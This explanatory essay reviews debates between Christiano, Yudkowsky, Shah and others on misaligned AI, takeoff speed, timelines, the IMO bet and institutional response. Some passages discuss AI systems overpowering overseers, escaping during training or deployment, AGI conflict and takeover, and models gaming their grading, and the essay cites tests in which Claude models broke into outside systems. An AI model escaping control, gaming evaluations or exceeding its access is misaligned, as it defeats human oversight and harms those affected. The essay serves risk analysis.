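Another reader asked what would happen if an alignment method that worked on weaker systems stopped working on stronger ones. Christiano thought that such methods typically work until the system can overpower or outsmart its overseers. After that, training no longer constrains most of its behaviour. This limits what we can learn from the experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, because none of those models could overpower its overseers.

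Christiano doubted that a failed AI would be a recognisable near miss that had absorbed some human values and lost others. He expected it to drift in directions that are very hard to predict, and to produce a universe with little connection to anything people care about. He still saw some room for hope:

- He put the chance that the result would be morally acceptable anyway at below 50 percent. Humans might have been in the AI's position, he reasoned, and a good cosmic citizen does not worry too much about who gets to shape the universe.
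- He gave a chance of perhaps 50 percent that the AI would leave humans a tiny share, such as 10⁻³⁰ of the universe. It might do so as part of a trade with other civilisations, or simply because so small a gift takes very little kindness.

Measured in ordinary matter, a share of 10⁻³⁰ is on the order of the mass of the Moon. People could survive on that while losing nearly everything they might have had. Christiano also warned that conflict between aggressive civilisations could lead to horrifying outcomes for humans.

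In the next reply, the writer, probably Shah, basically agreed with Christiano and divided the failures into three groups. The writer assigned 65 percent to an AI that keeps nothing of human values, 5 percent to one that keeps a part, such as a crude idea of happiness, and 30 percent to one that gets most things right but something important wrong. The last group included worlds in which people become enhanced digital minds but never leave Earth, because the AI has kept the rest of the universe. The writer had "barely thought about it" and had no story behind the 5 percent.

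If near misses are unlikely, developers cannot rely on achieving one deliberately. Someone asked whether a "semi-aligned" AGI, which would cause a dystopia but not extinction, might be easier to build than a fully aligned one. The reply was that building one would be even harder than aligning an AGI for a limited pivotal task.

### What evolution selected for

Karl von Wendt, another reader, asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. Von Wendt reasoned that if Yudkowsky would not, something in the way humans think must prevent it, and people could try to give the same thing to an AGI.

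Yudkowsky answered that from the perspective of natural selection he *would* destroy the world. He would change it in many ways, none of which would involve making lots of copies of his DNA. Millions of generations of selection had favoured making those copies, yet he did not care about it at all. He would give his fellow humans "nice stuff" because he happened to end up wanting this for them. The worry is that AI developers will do no better than natural selection did at producing minds that care about what they were selected for.

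Von Wendt found the answer reassuring because at least one set of goals that spares humanity evidently exists, and it runs on a network of neurons. The commenter ESRogs replied that almost everyone already wanted to put human values into AGI, and that "the devil is in the details". Another commenter, TurnTrout, said that how humans form their values was one of the most important and neglected questions in alignment.

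The analogy with human evolution proves that selecting for one goal can produce a mind that pursues others. It is weaker as a forecast, because nobody was there to monitor human desires as they evolved or to intervene when they began to drift. Developers can test a model and change its training partway through. How much this helps depends on how well their oversight detects problems.

### Pivotal acts, attack and defence

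Raemon asked whether Yudkowsky meant pivotal acts literally or as shorthand for the level of ability at which safety becomes critical. One commenter, answering from a mental model of Yudkowsky, said he meant them literally. On this account, the first AGI systems must carry out some huge, disruptive act or everyone dies, and the most plausible acts need abilities on the level of inventing nanotechnology. If a much weaker system were enough, Yudkowsky would want everyone to switch to it because it would be far safer.

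A reader proposed a narrow AI that simulates atoms and helps people design tiny machines. A sceptic answered that designs for such machines already exist and that the hard part is assembling them. Someone else asked how the nanotechnology would save anybody, since it would also speed up computer hardware.

Shah's plan was for researchers to find a way to align AI that takes few resources compared with making it more capable. Everyone would then use it, with regulation to bring in any holdouts. He expected Yudkowsky to agree that this would end the danger, but to call such a method magical. Shah said that some people influenced by Yudkowsky instead rejected the plan because it contained nothing like melting all the world's AI chips. He thought this missed the point, because a plan that ends the danger doesn't need to be dramatic.

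Byrnes saw another disagreement behind this one, about whether attack is much easier than defence. If it is, a single misaligned AGI made by accident in a secret military laboratory could be fatal, even if nearly everyone else builds well-behaved ones. Byrnes had no firm view on this himself. Shah agreed that the question mattered, though less to him than whether anyone can align highly capable systems at all.

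One commenter was hopeful about defence and cited research on AI players of the board game Hex, in which a player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the games. A toy model gives the same result. Each side draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a side with 99 percent of the computing power wins 99 percent of the time. But Hex players have the same moves and the same kind of goal, whereas in a conflict over humanity's survival only the defender has to keep people alive.

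Bensinger thought that attack had the advantage over defense, because one AI could use nuclear weapons on the other and no physical shield can withstand the strongest weapons that could be used against it. The hopeful commenter pointed out that the United States and Russia coexist despite this problem, since neither can be sure of destroying all the other's weapons in a first strike. An AGI could likewise make a trillion copies of itself, each ready to retaliate. Bensinger replied that nuclear deterrence works partly because governments care about their citizens, whereas an AGI might care about nothing on Earth and could keep a backup in space. The losses from a war on Earth would also be tiny compared with the resources of the universe that the winner would gain.

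The commenter tried to show with numbers that uncertainty would keep the peace. War would carry a 30 percent chance of losing 99 percent of everything an AGI values and a 70 percent chance of losing nothing, while peace would secure 60 percent for certain. These numbers actually favour war:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703

An AGI that maximises its expected gains would fight, because it would expect 0.703 from fighting and 0.6 from peace. It would prefer peace only if its chance of losing were above about 40 percent, so deterrence works only when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. The commenter was relying on uncertainty about who would win, which Bensinger did not expect. He wrote that if both sides know who would win, the stronger one will choose to fight.

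Shah's plan is therefore more fragile than it looks. A cheap alignment method would make misaligned systems rare, but if a single misaligned system could defeat all the others, regulators would have to catch every one.

### The later views of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction. The argument from evolution is again central. A taste for energy-rich food helped human ancestors survive, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems equally unforeseen desires. They also still reject the plan of having AI solve alignment, because they think an AI able to do so would already be too dangerous to trust.

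They propose a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI, with international monitoring of large collections of AI chips. The commenter who had spoken for Yudkowsky in the thread had allowed for something similar, saying that if people could end the danger before getting anywhere near AGI, they would not need to know how to align an AGI first.

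## Takeoff, timelines and institutions

Takeoff is AI's passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The faster it happens, the less time people would have to organise a halt or to notice that an alignment method had stopped working. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff for much of the autumn of 2021 without reaching agreement. The AMA added little, since neither of them made a new argument about it there.

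### Fast growth or a jump

Christiano expected world economic output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy normally grows at about 3 percent.

Christiano's forecast is about how much warning people get. If growth starts at 3 percent and the rate doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and then 192 percent, his forecast is right. By the end of the 48 percent year, output has more than doubled in four years, and no single year has yet doubled it. If the rate instead quadruples every year, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192, output grows by only 76 percent in the four years before the year in which it nearly triples, and his forecast is wrong.

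Christiano thought that progress is usually continuous in crowded fields, and that investors would put a lot of money into the valuable uses of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected something more abrupt. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed historical precedents, Bensinger said he was confused about why the gradual view relied on the claim that innovations almost always have a low impact. He imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and the modest effects of past inventions seemed to him to have little to do with it. He was right that history has little bearing on whether the algorithm exists, but it is more relevant to whether somebody would find a cruder version first, which the gradual view depends on.

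Economic statistics such as world output may also give no warning of a point of no return, even if AI improves smoothly. In Christiano's *AMA*, held in the spring of 2021, a reader argued that AI would probably bring about such a point before growth noticeably accelerated.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet on growth. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed three things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: a four-year doubling of the economy before the world ends, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and good but ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect that many programmers would ever earn that much, or that anyone would spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the danger. He was happy to bet on the doubling. Yudkowsky might win, for example,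 if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano admitted that such a bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end of the world.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give different probabilities for AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which top school-age mathematicians work on six problems over two days. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more. Christiano had at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

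He later explained the rules in a comment on a betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, as the contestants do. It could write many candidate proofs but would have to choose one to submit, and only complete solutions would count. A company could not make a hundred full-length attempts and report only the one that won.

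About a week before OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July 2025, traders on that market still put the chance at 45 percent. A reader noted the announcement that day under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, and Google announced a gold-medal result within days. Both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem were correct, but he conceded the bet on gold.

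Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit Yudkowsky should get, using the ratio of the probabilities each had given to what happened:

- If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- If none did: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling the weight was unreasonable as advice.

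He had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The odds of a hard takeoff would rise by a factor of about 2.3 and the odds of transformative AI by 2040 would double, so the medal would be about equally strong evidence for each.

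Yet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* Christiano also wrote that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. The two statements are compatible. A gold medal would suggest that progress depends on where people focus their engineering effort, and that a neglected field can advance quickly once someone works on it. That matters for takeoff if some ability crucial to AI research is still neglected, but AI research as a whole had become one of the most crowded fields by 2025.

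A medal was also a noisy measure of ability. A former olympiad contestant, who had served on the jury of a harder competition, pointed out that five of the six olympiad problems in 2015 were of kinds that specialised programs might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 of 42 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

The path to gold was fairly gradual, too. Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had underestimated the pace, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for underestimating it less. But an AI's move from silver to gold in a year is weak evidence for the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

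### Shah's dates and plans

A reader asked in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* for the year with a 10 percent chance of AGI, and for P(doom) if AGI came then. Shah answered 2030 and 20 percent. In another reply he gave the same year, with a "maybe", as his 10 percent date for systems that could pose an existential risk. He thought it much more likely that AGI would take longer.

Shah often planned around that early date, which complicated his answer when Barnett asked what he would do if AI arrived in half the time he expected. With a hypothetical median of 2050, for example, halving the time from 2022 would put AI's arrival in 2036, six years later than the date he was planning for. He therefore imagined halving the time to every date in his range, which would bring his 10 percent date forward to 2026. Even then, he would not do much differently, because of his position at DeepMind.

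Barnett also asked about a takeoff half as fast, in which the world economy might grow by 25 percent in its best year instead of 50. Shah replied that at 25 percent there would be no singularity, his word for an explosive takeoff, because technology would need decades or even centuries to mature. He said his work would stay the same if a real singularity peaked at half the speed, because everything that mattered to him would have happened well before the peak. Barnett expected a slower takeoff to bring much more oversight because people would have longer to adjust. He suggested that halving growth all the way from the present to the peak was a separate question. This question is more important for safety, and Shah did not say how such a slowdown would affect his plans.

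A peak as low as 25 percent would have changed his plans. He would have wanted to know how humanity had managed to move so slowly with "tons of obvious value lying around", and tried to use the same methods to get far more oversight of AI.

He also said that if he expected power to be concentrated in fewer hands, he would spend more time predicting which laboratory would build AGI, so that he could be there when it mattered. If he expected the first AGIs to look less like current systems, he would work less on language models and more on general theory. He would put less value on influence inside a company, and more on a correct solution, if alignment took fewer resources or society were more frightened of AI.

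Most of the changes Barnett proposed made little difference because each altered one quantity and left everything else the same. Shah noted that in practice the argument behind such a change would matter more, since it would also alter many of his other beliefs. If the risk of extinction fell from 10 to 5 percent because every kind of failure became half as likely, the expected harm from misalignment would halve, but the worst kinds of failure would still be the worst. Shah chooses his research by comparing them, so this change alone would not alter his choice. He would leave the field, though, if the risk fell to zero.

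### Before or after deployment

Takeoff speed also affects when an AI catastrophe would begin. Shah put 95 percent on it beginning after deployment, because deployed systems would be monitored less closely, run longer and receive far more inputs. Another commenter expected an early research AGI to vastly exceed human intelligence and destroy the world long before anybody put AGI to commercial use.

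The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Shah used "deployment" to mean giving a system inputs mainly to get useful outputs, rather than to see how it behaves and improve it. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its code has deployed that model in Shah's sense. If the model then escaped, both forecasts could be right.

They do conflict if a system becomes dangerous during training. Shah's argument from the number of inputs assumes that chances to escape are rare. Suppose a system that is already dangerous receives a million inputs before training ends, and each has a probability ε of giving it an opening. The chance that it finds none is:

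(1 − ε)^1,000,000

The chance of getting through training without an escape is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a billion, but about 0.005 percent if ε is one in 100,000. In the first case, an escape will almost certainly come later, during deployment, when the system receives many more inputs. A system far cleverer than its developers would presumably find more openings, so the commenter's forecast makes most sense if takeoff is abrupt enough for such a system to appear within a single training run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

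### Whether institutions behave sensibly

Slow takeoff helps only if somebody uses the time well. Raemon suspected that much of the disagreement about strategy was really about whether civilisation generally behaves sensibly. He posted a long list of questions about this in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, and Shah answered nearly all of them.

One question was whether the major AI organisations would realise that AI might end the world and have any process for dealing with that. Shah thought they clearly would, since they already had safety teams working on existential risk. He was more than 95 percent confident even about the larger technology companies, and thought it was probably true of Chinese ones if they became major AGI developers. Raemon then asked a harder question, how sufficient those processes would be. Shah's reply did not cover this, and having a safety team does not show that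 an organisation's process is sufficient.

Signer asked whether, before switching on GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), anyone had estimated the probability that it would kill everybody. Shah strongly predicted that nobody had. He expected that the developers had assumed, perhaps without saying so, that the model was too weak to do this. He assumed that safety teams would make such checks in future, but was less sure what people outside those teams thought.

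Shah expected government regulation to reduce the risk, because companies mostly trade safety against speed and even a random rule is unlikely to make them faster. One exception he thought of was a rule forcing companies to publish their research, which could speed everyone up. If a military race to build AGI counted as government intervention, he leaned towards thinking that intervention would be harmful overall, but he called that view "really unstable".

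He estimated that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time in or near AI safety, and 1,000 on AGI more generally. He declined to say how many were sensible, because people mean such different things by the word. He thought that prominent thinkers, including the participants in the debates, rarely abandon their grand theories, but that whole research communities change theories about every two to ten years. Smaller technical improvements spread in a week to a year. If AI went from harmless to overwhelming in a year or two, a community that takes at least two years to change its theory would probably still be using the old one.

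He thought civilisation was "pretty pathetic" at doing good compared with what it could do, because incentives are often crazy and small groups can veto good ideas. But he also thought the world still ran mostly smoothly, and that most people acted reasonably under their constraints. He said he would change his mind if someone offered a theory that predicted how societies respond to obscure problems as well as famous ones. It would have to explain seat-belt laws, property taxes and the light regulation of knives as well as the response to COVID.

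In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Raemon asked whether CEV was meant to be visibly fair, so that rival projects would have less reason to race. Yudkowsky said that this was intentional, but he no longer had much hope that it would work. He doubted that other AGI projects understood the danger of one group seizing control of the future, and projects that didn't understand it would have no reason to trust CEV as a solution.

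A gradual takeoff might also bring warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. One commenter considered encouraging companies to put the best available AI into products quickly, so that more accidents would happen while systems were still weak. The commenter guessed that this would do more harm than good, because it would make reckless deployment normal and might bring dangerous systems sooner.

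Shah said that changing his mind on any of Raemon's questions would shift his P(doom) somewhat, but he thought disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more. This fits his view that the outcome depends mainly on the strength of technical oversight. If intelligence can leap suddenly, even sensible institutions may have no time to act.

### The pace of progress since 2022

Christiano's early views combined a gradual takeoff with fairly distant AGI, and a commenter on the olympiad bet recalled that people had come to treat the two as one position. But AI can improve gradually and still reach AGI soon, and most of the later evidence supports that combination.

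In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (April 2025) assumed that general AI abilities would not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grew gradually. They used this assumption to justify testing safety measures on existing systems and adjusting them as systems improve. But if AI systems start doing most AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and so could AI's abilities. Even if the assumption holds, then, developers are not guaranteed several calm years in which to react.

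METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025. By the November 2026 report, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

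The fairly steady doubling is mild evidence for continuity, since Yudkowsky expected surprises, but it doesn't rule out a later jump. It is much stronger evidence for short timelines, although it comes mostly from one kind of work.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked 60,000 dollars that US output per head would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked 240,000 dollars that it would not. The bettors agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. A win for his side would not by itself meet Christiano's condition, because four years of growth at 15 percent add up to only 75 percent.

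Christiano has become far more worried about the near future. In early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 percent. In November 2026, *Forbes Australia* reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he had told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

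This large change in his timelines doesn't necessarily mean that he now expects a jump, but it fits poorly with the economic warning he once predicted. If world output grows by an ordinary rate of about 3 percent in 2026, it would have to grow by almost 25 percent a year from 2027 through 2029 to double over the four years to the end of 2029. A takeover within Christiano's three years would therefore probably come before any four-year doubling, much as the reader had suggested to him in 2021.
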